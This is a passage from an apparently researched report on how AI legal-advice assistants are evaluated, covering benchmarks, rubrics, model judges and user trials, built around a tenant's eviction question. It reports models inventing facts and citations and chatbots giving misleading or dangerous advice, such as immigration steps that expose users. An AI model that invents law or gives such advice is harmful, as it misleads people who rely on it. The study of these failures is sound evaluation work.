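| Right: "He can't. Stay where you are, because he has to warn you in writing 60 days ahead." | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The wrong answer shares eight of its ten words with the reference. The other two, "yes" and "4", could lead to the tenant losing their home. The right answer gives the same advice as the reference but shares only "you", "60" and "days" with it. METEOR might match a few more of the right answer's words, but it can't detect that changing 60 to 4 ruins the advice either.

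Louis and colleagues tested the written answers of four small open models on LLeQA. They considered ROUGE inadequate, chose METEOR because it matches human judgement of long texts better, and left human marking for later work. The best METEOR score was 20.4 out of 100, from WizardLM after training on LLeQA.

They then read ten randomly chosen test cases closely. WizardLM and another model, Vicuna, wrote impeccable and persuasive French, but many of the facts, dates, sources and conditions appeared to be invented. A third model, Guanaco, tended to write convoluted or nonsensical sentences, yet after training its METEOR score was 20.1, slightly above Vicuna's 19.7. Ten cases are too few to show how often models invent things, and these models date from 2023, but the cases do show that a model can get a respectable METEOR score while making up law.

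Newer scores such as BERTScore use a neural network to compare words by meaning, so they give more credit for paraphrase. They don't measure legal accuracy either, and different scores can rank the same answers differently. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Chinese consultation questions, GPT-4o scored 13 points higher than Qwen3-14B on single-word BLEU, but Qwen3-14B scored higher on BERTScore and with a model judge.

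### Faulty reference answers

Overlap scores are valid only if the reference answers are right. Lu and colleagues checked the answers in the consultation part of LawBench, a widely used Chinese benchmark. This part has 500 questions and answers from online advice platforms, and they judged 340 of the answers (68%) to be faulty.

Some of the faults were plain errors. One answer, to a dispute over recovering a property, discussed an unrelated unpaid debt. Another said that every owner in a building must sign a service contract, although a contract signed by the owners' committee binds them all. A system that stated this rule correctly would have lost marks. Other faults were omissions, such as a missing reference to local retirement rules, so 68% isn't the share of answers that would have misled someone.

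The corrected answers are harder to trust than the criticism of the original ones. A language model flagged possible errors and drafted new answers, and legal professionals reviewed them line by line. Lu and colleagues then tested their own system, JurisMA, against the corrected answers, and it came first on most measures. Its ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the corrected text, was 31.1, compared with 27.3 for its best rival. But they had trained JurisMA on JurisCQAD, whose answers they had prepared in a similar way. JurisMA may therefore have learned the wording and layout of the corrected answers, which would raise its overlap scores. Human raters also preferred JurisMA, giving it 4.14 for legal soundness and GPT-4o 3.54, so its lead may be real but smaller than the overlap scores suggest.

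Lu and colleagues use the same question twice, once to show a corrected answer and once to showcase JurisMA. It asks whether a parent's 2011 drunk driving affects a child's application to an aviation school. The corrected answer adds that the driving led to an administrative penalty and cites the rules on background checks for aviation. JurisMA's answer omits both and concludes that the driving won't affect the application because it wasn't a crime. GPT-4o's answer mentions the penalty and the schools' admission rules, and concludes that the effect may be limited. Lu and colleagues call JurisMA's answer the most accurate, but GPT-4o's seems closer to their correction.

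People outside the team should correct faulty reference answers before they see any system's output. The team should also publish every system's score against both the old and new answers, so readers can see how much the corrections changed the ranking.

Citations also need to be checked. Bhambhoria and colleagues' paper gives a link about pet custody as the source for an answer about a lease. Their automatic marking could not have caught this because it compared only the text of the answers.

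That marking was also lenient about omissions. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference and judged whether it contained less, more, the same, something contradictory or something not comparable. An answer that gave only part of the reference counted as fully consistent with it. If the reference answer to a tenant's question gave the 60-day rule and its exception, an answer with only the rule would count as consistent. This may help explain why under 5% of GPT-4's own answers counted as factually wrong.

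### Writing a rubric

A rubric replaces the single reference text with a list of specific points, often weighted, that a good answer should contain. Here is one for a tenant who writes only, "my landlord says i have to be out by friday. can he do that?"

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a landlord must normally give 60 days' written notice | 3 |
| Asks how much rent the tenant owes, or says that the answer changes at two months' arrears | 4 |
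| Names something the tenant should do before Friday | 2 |
| Says where the tenant can get help | 1 |

The arrears get the most points because the answer depends on them. Now consider two replies:

> Your landlord has to give you 60 days' written notice, so you don't have to leave on Friday. Write to him today and tell him that, and ring the tenants' advice line if he threatens you.

> It depends on how far behind you are with the rent. I'd add up what you owe tonight, because if it's two months or more, he probably can make you leave on Friday.

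The first reply misses only the arrears, and the second misses the notice rule and the advice line, but both score 6 out of 10. If the tenant owes two months' rent, the first reply could leave them with nowhere to go on Friday, whereas the second tells them to check for arrears.

Negative points can separate the two. *LexRubric* gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points and calculates the score as

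score = points earned, including negative ones / total of the positive points

Adding the criterion "Tells the tenant that they can stay, or that they must go, without knowing the arrears", worth −4 points, would lower the first reply's score to 2 out of 10 and leave the second's at 6.

The wording of each criterion matters as much as its weight. *LexRubric*'s experts had to write criteria that were legally correct, relevant to the question, free of overlap, limited to one requirement each, answerable with yes or no, and possible to judge from the answer alone. These rules would improve several criteria that a lawyer might draft for the tenant:

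| Draft | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "Explains the notice rule and the exception" | Two requirements in one | A separate criterion for each |
| "Conveys the urgency well" | A matter of degree | "Names something the tenant should do before Friday" |
| "States the correct notice period" | The judge has to know the law | "Says that the notice period is 60 days" |
| "Explains how to recover the deposit" | The tenant didn't ask | Delete it |

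Several lawyers should write criteria independently before anyone merges the lists, as three experts did for each question in *LexRubric*. The team then had three Qwen3 models of very different sizes answer the questions, and flagged any question on which a smaller model beat a larger one or the scores barely differed. Experts repaired the rubrics where they could and dropped the remaining weak items, leaving 649 of the 872 questions.

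This check finds vague criteria, but it relies on the larger model always giving the better answer. A small model's question about the rent could deserve a higher score than a large model's confident advice that the tenant stay put, but the check would flag that result as suspicious. A safer check is to write one good answer and several with known mistakes, then confirm that the rubric ranks them correctly.

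Writing rubrics is expensive. The expert work for *LexRubric* cost about $154,000, or $237 for each question that survived.

### Two rubric benchmarks with different winners

Shi and colleagues' PLawBench has 850 questions: 60 consultations, 750 case analyses and 40 legal documents. Each consultation criterion, like the arrears criterion in the tenancy rubric, concerns a fact that affects the outcome but that the client left out, so the system must ask about it. PLawBench is therefore a better test of whether a system asks for missing facts than most rubric benchmarks, although consultations make up only 7% of its questions and count for 20% of the overall score.

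Shi and colleagues illustrate the value of rubrics with an answer about a couple who divorced on paper, kept living together and won the lottery. A model judge gave it 76.5 out of 80 without a rubric. With one, the score fell to 49 because the answer omitted a reasoning step and a relevant article of law. They chose the example to make their point, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

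*LexRubric* grades answers to 473 consultation questions and 176 exam-style questions against 12,337 yes/no criteria. In its June 2026 results, Kimi K2.6 led with 75.21%, but its margin over Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (75.12%) is well within the range of chance. Kimi K2.6 scored 81.59% on the exam questions and 72.84% on the consultations, and most strong models also did better on the exam questions. On the 117 questions where every model scored below 75%, the best model averaged 51.30%.

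The two benchmarks disagree about GPT-5.2, which came first on PLawBench in January 2026 and 14th of 18 on LexRubric.

| Model | PLawBench, consultations | PLawBench, overall | LexRubric, consultations | LexRubric, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.57% | 69.67% | 57.22% | 56.43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.76% | 64.75% | 71.88% | 74.35% |

The rankings probably differ partly because the benchmarks give points for different things. PLawBench's consultation criteria reward questions about missing facts. Almost two thirds of LexRubric's consultation criteria concern legal accuracy and reasoning, and GPT-5.2 scored only 37.75% for accuracy on LexRubric's consultation tasks. A model can be good at finding out what the tenant owes but poor at Chinese law, so a buyer should read a sample of the criteria before relying on either ranking.

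GPT-5.2's first place on PLawBench is also doubtful. Its printed score for legal documents is 68.58%, but the two parts of that score, 58.25% and 63.42%, average 60.84%. If 60.84% is right, GPT-5.2's overall score would be 67.35%, and GPT-5 would lead with 67.76%.

### Requiring every point

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, marks work more strictly. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduces 1,250 tasks from 24 practice areas in large law firms, with over 75,000 yes/no criteria. In one task, the system reads the contracts of a company up for sale and reports which of them the sale would disrupt. To pass, the report must meet all 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the deal.

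HLAB, Vals AI's test, marks 120 private tasks from Harvey by this rule. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest pass rate, 27.08%, though it met 96.30% of the criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and passed 16.25% of the tasks. With 120 tasks, the margin of error on the top pass rate is about 8 percentage points.

Some of the gap arises because a system must meet every criterion to pass a task, and tasks in the public set have about 60 criteria on average. A system that had a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass about 10% of 60-criterion tasks (0.963⁶⁰). Gemini 4 Argon's higher pass rate suggests its failures cluster in certain tasks.

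The same arithmetic magnifies marking mistakes. If a judge wrongly failed just 1% of criteria, a perfect system would pass only about 55% of tasks with 60 criteria. A criterion that no system can meet makes the whole task impossible to pass. Harvey has since removed 17 such criteria from the private set. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass before the removal.

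Requiring systems to meet every criterion also does little to distinguish weak systems from one another. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the first results from a separate run of the private tasks in July, shows 13 of 28 models tied at zero. The company now also reports how many tasks a system passes when it is allowed to miss one or two criteria.

Both replies to the tenant fail under Harvey's rule. The first should fail, but the rule would also fail a reply that left out only the advice line. A better rule for tenants would make one or two criteria essential and add up points for the rest. A reply should fail if it ignores the arrears, or gives a flat yes or no without information about them, however many other points it earns.

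An answer can meet every criterion and still contain invented content, because the criteria cover only what it should include. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work with any invention that would mislead the reader. Harvey's studies had found that invented content strongly affects which work lawyers prefer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of the 15 leading entries (96.0%) but averaged 1.68 serious inventions per task and passed 8.9% of tasks. The leader, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met fewer criteria (94.4%) but averaged 0.03 serious inventions and passed 20.8%.

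### Do model judges agree with lawyers?

Paying lawyers to mark every answer from every system would be too expensive, so most rubric benchmarks use a model as the judge. To choose theirs, Shi and colleagues had three legal experts mark answers to a sample of at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. They then measured how closely each candidate judge's marks followed the experts', on a scale where 1 means perfect correlation.

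| Judge | Consultations | Case analyses | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.847 | 0.614 | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.469 | 0.814 | 0.710 |

GPT-5.1 was the best judge of case analyses and by far the worst judge of consultations. A tester who had checked it only on case analyses would have trusted it to grade advice to clients. The consultation figures may come from only a handful of questions, so even 0.861 is a rough estimate. Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge's marks are too high or too low. A judge that scored every answer 20 points above the experts would correlate perfectly with them, but its inflated scores would let bad systems pass.

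*LexRubric* reports a more direct measure, the share of individual criteria on which judge and expert reach the same verdict. Three experts marked answers by six models to 50 questions, and the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.36% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge and an expert disagree on about one criterion in five, or four or five criteria in a typical consultation. These disagreements matter less for ranking models, because many cancel out over hundreds of questions. The judge and the experts put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order. But the disagreements matter a great deal for deciding whether a particular reply to a tenant was safe.

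Before relying on a judge, a tester should have two lawyers independently mark the same 200 criteria. A judge that agrees with the lawyers on 80% is about as good as a third lawyer if they agree with each other on 82%, but not if they agree on 97%. The tester should also check the essential criteria separately, because each time the judge wrongly accepts one, it passes a dangerous reply. For example, a lenient judge might accept "if you've fallen behind, try talking to him" as asking about the arrears.

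### Judges and their makers' models

An AI judge may also favour answers from its own maker's models, perhaps because their style resembles its own. Bhambhoria and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark GPT-4's answers, so their results couldn't show whether the high score reflected good legal advice or a shared style.

More recent evidence on whether AI judges favour their own or related models is fairly reassuring. Lu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it gave its own answers an average of 3.36 and Qwen3-14B's 3.43. *LexRubric* used a Qwen judge and ranked Qwen models near the top, but replacing the judge with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5 left the order of the 18 models almost unchanged. Artificial Analysis found minimal self-preference among its three judges, from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic, and averages their marks as a precaution.

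None of this proves that a particular judge is fair on a particular test. *DLawBench* bars judges from marking models made by their own company, which is sensible if enough other judges are available. The alternative is to compare the judge's scores with lawyers' scores. Suppose the judge gives its own company's answers an average of 74 and a rival's 68, while lawyers give the same answers 71 and 69. The judge's gap is six points and the lawyers' is two, so up to four points of the judge's gap may be favouritism.

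### Asking lawyers which answer they prefer

Ranjan and Ma, in *Motivations for Reframing Large Language Model Benchmarking for Legal Applications*, doubt that point scores can capture quality at all. They criticise an earlier Harvey benchmark because its weights looked arbitrary, with style and structure worth much less than individual facts. They also note that even senior lawyers rarely reach the same conclusion. They propose showing senior lawyers unlabelled work by people and several models, then asking which they prefer and why.

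Asking people which answer they prefer brings out qualities that nobody thought to list as criteria. When Bhambhoria and colleagues asked law students to comment on GPT-4's marking, the students mostly preferred the human answers, which they found more direct and better supported by citations. But their comments refer to "the human answer" and "GPT-4" by name, so they knew which was which. Ranjan and Ma are right to insist on blind comparison, which keeps that knowledge from influencing preferences.

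A preference can show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good enough. If both replies ignored the arrears, the lawyers would still have to choose one. Ranjan and Ma also concede that lawyers and firms may differ so much in taste that nobody can reproduce the results. A more basic problem for advice to the public is that lawyers may prefer the answer they would like to receive themselves.

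Preferences are most useful for checking a rubric. If ten lawyers read the two six-point replies to the tenant and nine prefer the one about the arrears, the points are wrong and the tester should change them. Harvey's all-or-nothing marking avoids arbitrary weights, but it treats every criterion as equally essential, which is a stronger assumption than most weighting schemes require.

### What rubrics tend to miss

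Rubrics written by lawyers usually focus on legal content. In *LexRubric*, 593 of the 12,337 criteria (about 5%) concern clarity and structure, which includes matching the technical depth to the user. The leading models score over 90% on these criteria. PLawBench's six headings include legal reasoning, procedure and professional standards, but none covers whether the client can understand the answer. A reply that told the tenant "the exception under article 14 is contingent on the quantum of arrears" could earn the four points for arrears even if the tenant didn't understand it.

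Bhambhoria and colleagues told the law students who wrote their reference answers to avoid legalese and keep to 200 to 300 characters. A rubric can include plain language as a yes/no criterion, such as "Explains every legal term it uses" or "Uses the word 'rent', not 'arrears'".

Rubrics without negative points also encourage long answers, because extra material can raise the score but never lower it. A 900-word reply about deposits, repairs, harassment and court fees could score 10 out of 10 even if it didn't ask about the rent until the sixth paragraph. A criterion such as "Asks about the rent in the first three sentences" would reward a system for putting the important point where a frightened reader will see it.

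A next step also has to be one the person can take. "Apply to the court for an order to stop the eviction" is something to do before Friday, so it earns the two points for urgency, but few tenants could manage it alone in four days. A better criterion is "Names something the tenant can do before Friday without paying anyone". Advice such as "add up your unpaid rent tonight" would meet it.

The criterion about where to get help has a similar weakness. As written, it gives a reply a point for naming any advice line, including one the system invented or one that closed last year. The judge needs a list of real services with their current phone numbers and opening hours, and a reply that gives the tenant a number that doesn't work should lose points.

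## Checking scores against real users and outcomes

A rubric grades the text of an answer, not how well it helps a tenant who needs to know whether they can stay in their home. Testers can check whether higher scores go with better help in four ways: by comparing the rankings that different tests produce, by watching lay users solve problems with an assistant, by running trials with lawyers or law students, and by auditing the product that the public uses. Comparing rankings costs almost nothing because the scores are already public. Trials cost far more, and few have been done in law.

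### Do exam rankings match consultation rankings?

The best argument for the simpler tests is that models that do well on one legal test tend to do well on others. If models rank in the same order on exams as in consultations, a buyer could use the exam and save the expense of simulated clients.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same n models agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

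Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

*LexRubric* tested the same 18 models on exam-style and consultation questions. The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 98, which gives a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.90. This overstates the agreement, because four of the models are far behind the rest and almost any test would put them at the bottom. Among the other 14, ρ is 0.78. With only 14 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

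A buyer may care more about how much consultation quality they would lose by choosing a model on its exam score. Kimi K2.6 has the highest exam score, and its consultation score is only 0.33 points below the best. The loss would be much larger for a buyer choosing between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because DeepSeek-V3.2 scores four points higher on the exam but 14 points lower on consultations.

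Both halves of *LexRubric* use open answers, the same judge and the same style of rubric, so their scores probably agree more than scores from a multiple-choice test and a consultation would. Answer format alone seems not to matter much, since four-option scores and marks for written answers correlated closely (ρ = 0.91) across the 26 models that Fan and colleagues tested on LEXam. But the written exam answers were still replies to questions that a professor had prepared.

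A harder check is whether exam scores predict how well a model interviews a simulated client. *LexRubric* and *DLawBench* both tested the same ten models, not counting DeepSeek-V3.2, which they seem to have run in different versions. The table ranks the ten on each test, using *DLawBench*'s legal reasoning score (Resolution) on its Chinese cases.

| Model | *LexRubric* exam | *LexRubric* consultation questions | *DLawBench* interviews |
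|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| LegalOne-8B | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The correlation between exam and interview scores is weak (ρ = 0.41) and, with only ten models, consistent with no correlation. It rises to 0.93 when GPT-5.2 is excluded. A buyer who relied on the exam would have judged eight or nine of the ten models roughly correctly but rejected the best interviewer.

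Part of the explanation may be that GPT-5.2 asks better questions. It asked 61% of the questions on *DLawBench*'s lists for the Chinese cases, and none of the other nine models asked more than 46%. An exam can't test that skill. But GPT-5.2 also led the ten on legal reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with its last place on an exam in the same country's law. The two teams may have run it with different settings, and they used different judges.

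Exam scores also agreed with the interview results more closely than scores on *LexRubric*'s own consultation questions did (0.41 against 0.26, or 0.93 against 0.73 without GPT-5.2). Ten models are too few to conclude that exams predict better, but a test built from consultation questions doesn't necessarily predict performance in a consultation, particularly if its builders have tidied up the questions.

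Other evidence on whether models that are good at one legal skill are also good at others is mixed. Across *DLawBench*'s 26 models, scores for information gathering and legal reasoning have a correlation of 0.94, although the same judges scored both from the same conversations. *LexGenius* (2025) tested 12 models on 20 legal abilities and found that most correlated only weakly. Those low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models were mostly small, some were old, and scores from 12 models are noisy.

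Exam scores are therefore a reasonable way to rule out weak models but a poor way to choose between good ones. Nobody seems to have published a study that gives 20 or more models of similar strength a multiple-choice test, a retrieval test and simulated interviews, all on the same area of one country's law, which would show whether the tests can rank good models. Even if all three sets of results agreed perfectly, they would show only which models are better than others, and the best model could still leave tenants worse off than if they had asked a friend.

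### What happens when lay users rely on the advice

People already take real disputes to chatbots. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The figure was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. JUSTICE recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel whose members may be more at ease with chatbots than most people. Many of the problems were about housing, debt or work, which largely fall outside legal aid, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026).

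It is harder to establish whether these users can tell good advice from bad. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from three lawyers in three experiments with 288 British adults. The 18 problems covered traffic, planning and property law and were inspired by real questions on a British legal advice forum.

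| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Advice from GPT-4o | Advice from lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, author hidden | 50 | Confidence in acting on it, from 1 to 9 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1, author named | 50 | The same | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2, author hidden | 78 | The same | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 3, author hidden | 110 | Whether a lawyer or a model wrote it | Told apart better than chance | Told apart better than chance |

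Participants were slightly but reliably more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers' when they didn't know who had written it. The difference was too small to be reliable when they knew. The lawyers worked unpaid and one of them was on the research team, so their answers may not be the best a paying client would get.

The experiments didn't mark the advice for correctness, so they can't show whether participants were right to prefer the AI's. One printed example suggests they may not have been. A council had told a homeowner to put up a plain timber fence instead of a coloured metal one. The lawyer explained that the national rules limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. GPT-4o advised complying with the council, so a homeowner who followed that advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

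High user satisfaction is weak evidence that an assistant gives good advice, and users may not catch its mistakes later. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines how Reddit users say they check AI legal advice before acting on it. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) cite that paper as evidence that lay people often either make no outside check or ask a second chatbot. Reddit posts can show how people check but not how often things go wrong, because people choose which stories to tell.

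No published legal trial seems to have compared a model working alone with a lay person using the same model on the same problem. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a randomised trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked them to name a condition that might explain it and decide what kind of care to seek (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

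| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In a medical study, people who used a model did no better than the control group. Users often left out details and didn't always pick up the model's correct suggestions. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do, and tests of legal help that rely on simulated clients may have the same problem.

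The 60-point gap isn't a reliable estimate for law, because the participants were acting out someone else's illness. A real tenant knows their own story, may have a letter and a rent book to hand, and can go back to the assistant the next day. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions. But nothing about law makes the problem less likely, and students without legal training in *LexPilot*'s pilot left out key details when they described someone else's case. The trial supports treating a benchmark score as an upper bound on the help a lay user gets.

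A legal version would be simple to build around the tenancy problem. Volunteers receive the landlord's letter, a rent account with two missed payments and a receipt for the deposit. They then say whether the tenant has to leave on Friday and what the tenant should do before then. Half use the assistant, and half use anything else they like. The tester also gives the assistant a lawyer's summary of the same facts and asks it the same questions.

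Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time on its own, volunteers using it are right 60% of the time, and volunteers without it are right 55% of the time. The assistant then raises its users' accuracy by only five points, and 30 points of its own accuracy are lost in the conversation. Teaching it more law would recover little of that loss. Its developer should work on how it asks about the rent and how clearly it states its conclusion.

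### Trials with lawyers, law students and legal-aid offices

Trials with legally trained people are more common. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool for reviewing debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit, so a careful reviewer may be the debtor's only protection. People using the tool were faster and more accurate, and the researchers think theirs may be the first study to find both improvements on a legal task.

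Three earlier trials had less complete results. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students drafting assignments and found that GPT-4 made them much faster but changed the quality of their work little or not at all. Tan and colleagues (2025) had four software lawyers check licences with a specially trained model, which saved a lot of time, but they didn't measure any change in accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of helping 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In that trial, the benefit depended on how the tool presented its output, which a model's test score can't measure.

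None of these results applies directly to tenants. A lawyer who reads that the notice period is 60 days can check for exceptions, but a tenant probably won't think to. Trials with professionals are therefore good evidence about a tool for caseworkers in an advice centre but weak evidence about a chatbot for their clients.

Other studies use law students as judges. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, had 50 law students rate anonymous work by five models and a lawyer with one year's experience. The lawyer had six hours for each of five tasks, all based on one dispute about an insect in a restaurant drink. The students rated the lawyer slightly below every model at spotting the issues and rated Claude 3 highest. The models did badly at legal research and often invented material. One student noticed that Llama 2 had made up evidence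 of a complaint on the hotel's website.

Hemrajani also asked the students which answers a human had written. For the advice task, 55% thought a human wrote GPT-4's answer, compared with 48% for the lawyer's. All the published percentages are multiples of one thirty-third, so apparently only 33 students answered, and the difference is 18 students against 16. The study's more serious weakness is that it uses a single problem, so its fifty raters can show fairly precisely what students think of one set of answers but not how the models would do on a different problem, such as an eviction.

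Testing AI in a working legal-aid service involves real clients, but it also creates new difficulties. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) describes how Frank Bold, a Czech public-interest law organisation, let people put legal questions to GPT-4 in 2023. Each person could ask one question, waited up to three minutes for the answer and could not follow up, so a tenant who left out a relevant fact about the rent had no chance to add it. Partway through, the organisation added selected legislation to the tool's sources. It also used different versions of GPT-4, so users at the start and the end were testing different systems. Anyone who repeats the experiment should keep the system unchanged throughout, or at least record which version gave each answer.

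About a quarter of Frank Bold's users chose to receive their answer by email. If an office has a client's email address and consent, it can write again a month later to ask what happened, information that no benchmark includes.

Legal-aid offices can also run a randomised trial fairly, because they already turn people away. An office could give its usual leaflet to everyone it can't take on and also offer the assistant to a random half of them. Nobody would lose help they would otherwise have had. A caseworker should read the conversations each day and step in if the assistant has told someone to move out.

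### Auditing the product people use

A benchmark usually tests a model through its API, an interface that lets software send questions to the model directly. The public uses an app, which may add hidden instructions, safety filters, web search and information about the user. Escher and colleagues point out that even when a company offers a dated copy of a model, the safety systems around it can change. They also cite a 2026 conference paper whose title states its finding, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.

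A tester can measure the difference by putting every question through both routes on the same day and comparing the answers. A tester who can afford to test only one route should choose the one the public uses.

The app can also change the answer by supplying facts the user didn't give. Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, through a university's web interface, whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning. The reply began by assuming the user was in California, although the question named no state. The interface may have passed on a location, or the model may have guessed. A tester should therefore ask from inside the country or state whose law applies, using the kind of account most users have, and repeat some questions as if from elsewhere.

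Escher and colleagues' own audit is the largest of legal chatbots. They took 65 American court cases in which someone without a licence had illegally given legal help, in areas such as immigration, bankruptcy and foreclosure. They rewrote each case as a first-person story with three follow-up requests and gave the stories to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Two versions of each story, each run three times, produced 26,910 responses. A language model classified 58.4% of them as going beyond general information and applying the law to the person's situation, which only lawyers may do in most American states. This figure is approximate because the model's agreement with human experts was moderate (a kappa of about 0.6).

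Newer models gave more of this advice and referred people to lawyers less often. Claude Fable 5 gave far more of it than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Escher and colleagues connect the difference to a change in Anthropic's published principles, which in 2023 told the model to suggest a lawyer instead of appearing to give specific legal advice. A company can change the help its chatbot gives a tenant by changing a policy, without changing the chatbot's score on a legal exam.

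The 58.4% figure does not measure bad advice. Telling the tenant "if you owe two months' rent, he probably can" applies the law to the tenant's facts, so it would count against a chatbot in the audit but earn points under a consultation rubric. A chatbot could score perfectly in the audit by reciting article 12 and recommending a lawyer. The audit tests compliance with the law on who may give advice, but its second part is more useful to a buyer who wants to know about quality.

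In that part, four attorneys each read ten transcripts in their own field. They found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. Invented citations worried them less than chatbots that invited users to rely on the advice without asking for essential facts. In immigration cases, some of the suggested steps would have made people more visible to the officials trying to deport them. Some chatbots also asked for sensitive information they didn't need, and the confidentiality that covers talks with a lawyer doesn't protect what a user tells a chatbot. Forty transcripts are too few to estimate how often any of these faults occurs. The research team wrote the prompts and acknowledges that real users would phrase things differently.

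### Which outcomes to record

Researchers need to decide what counts as help before they begin a study with real users. Four outcomes cover most of what counts, and each must be measured at a different time.

| Outcome | When to record it | For the tenant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Straight after the conversation | Can say that the answer depends on whether two months' rent is overdue | People can understand advice and not follow it |
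| Action in time | On the deadline | Added up the rent and rang the advice line before Friday | Doing something quickly isn't good if it is the wrong thing |
| Result | Some months later | Stayed, agreed a later date, or left with the debt settled | Depends on the landlord, the court and the facts |
| Harm | Throughout | Moved out without needing to, missed a hearing, or paid money not owed | Rare, and people who were harmed may stop replying |

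For a public service, the best main outcome to measure is probably whether tenants took the right action in time. The action happens soon after the advice, testers can check it against a document or call record, and Hagan's study found procedural errors the most harmful. A lawyer who doesn't know which group a tenant was in should judge whether the action was right.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

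n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 40% of tenants take the right step in time without the assistant and the tester hopes for 55% with it, each group needs 170 people. Harm is much harder to detect. If 2% of tenants move out unnecessarily without the assistant and 4% with it, each group needs about 1,140. A trial with 170 people per group could easily show that the assistant helps but miss that it doubles the number of tenants who move out unnecessarily. Even if none of the 170 people using it came to harm, the true rate of harm could be nearly 2%.

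Small trials should investigate every case of harm individually. The tester should read the conversation, find out whether the advice caused the harm, and add the case to the fixed tests that every new version has to pass. The tester should also phone people who drop out, since a tenant who has been evicted is less likely to fill in a survey.

### Why winning in court is a poor measure

Court records are a limited measure of the quality of legal help, though they are public and require no survey. Most disputes never reach a judge, and a tenant who takes good advice to settle doesn't appear as a winner. The result also depends on the facts. A tenant who owes two months' rent should normally lose under article 14, however good the advice.

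The win rate can fall even when an assistant helps more people win. Suppose that 20 of 100 tenants contest their eviction without an assistant and 12 of them win, a rate of 60%. With an assistant, 50 contest and 25 win, a rate of 50%. Thirteen more tenants keep their homes, but another 17 contest and lose, and may have to pay legal costs. The number of wins is therefore an incomplete measure too.

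Early figures on people who represent themselves with AI may have the same problem. Escher and colleagues report that the number of people filing without a lawyer in American federal civil courts has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT came out. They also cite evidence that litigants who draft court documents with AI get worse results. Some individual litigants have succeeded with AI, and judges have penalised some for citing cases that don't exist.

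The rise in filings is consistent with the idea that chatbots help people start cases they would otherwise have dropped, but other things have also changed since 2022. The worse results could mean that AI drafts are bad, or that AI users include more people who have weak cases or would otherwise have filed nothing. If researchers identify AI drafts by their mistakes, they will count careful AI users in the comparison group, which makes the AI group look worse than it is. Federal figures also leave out most evictions.

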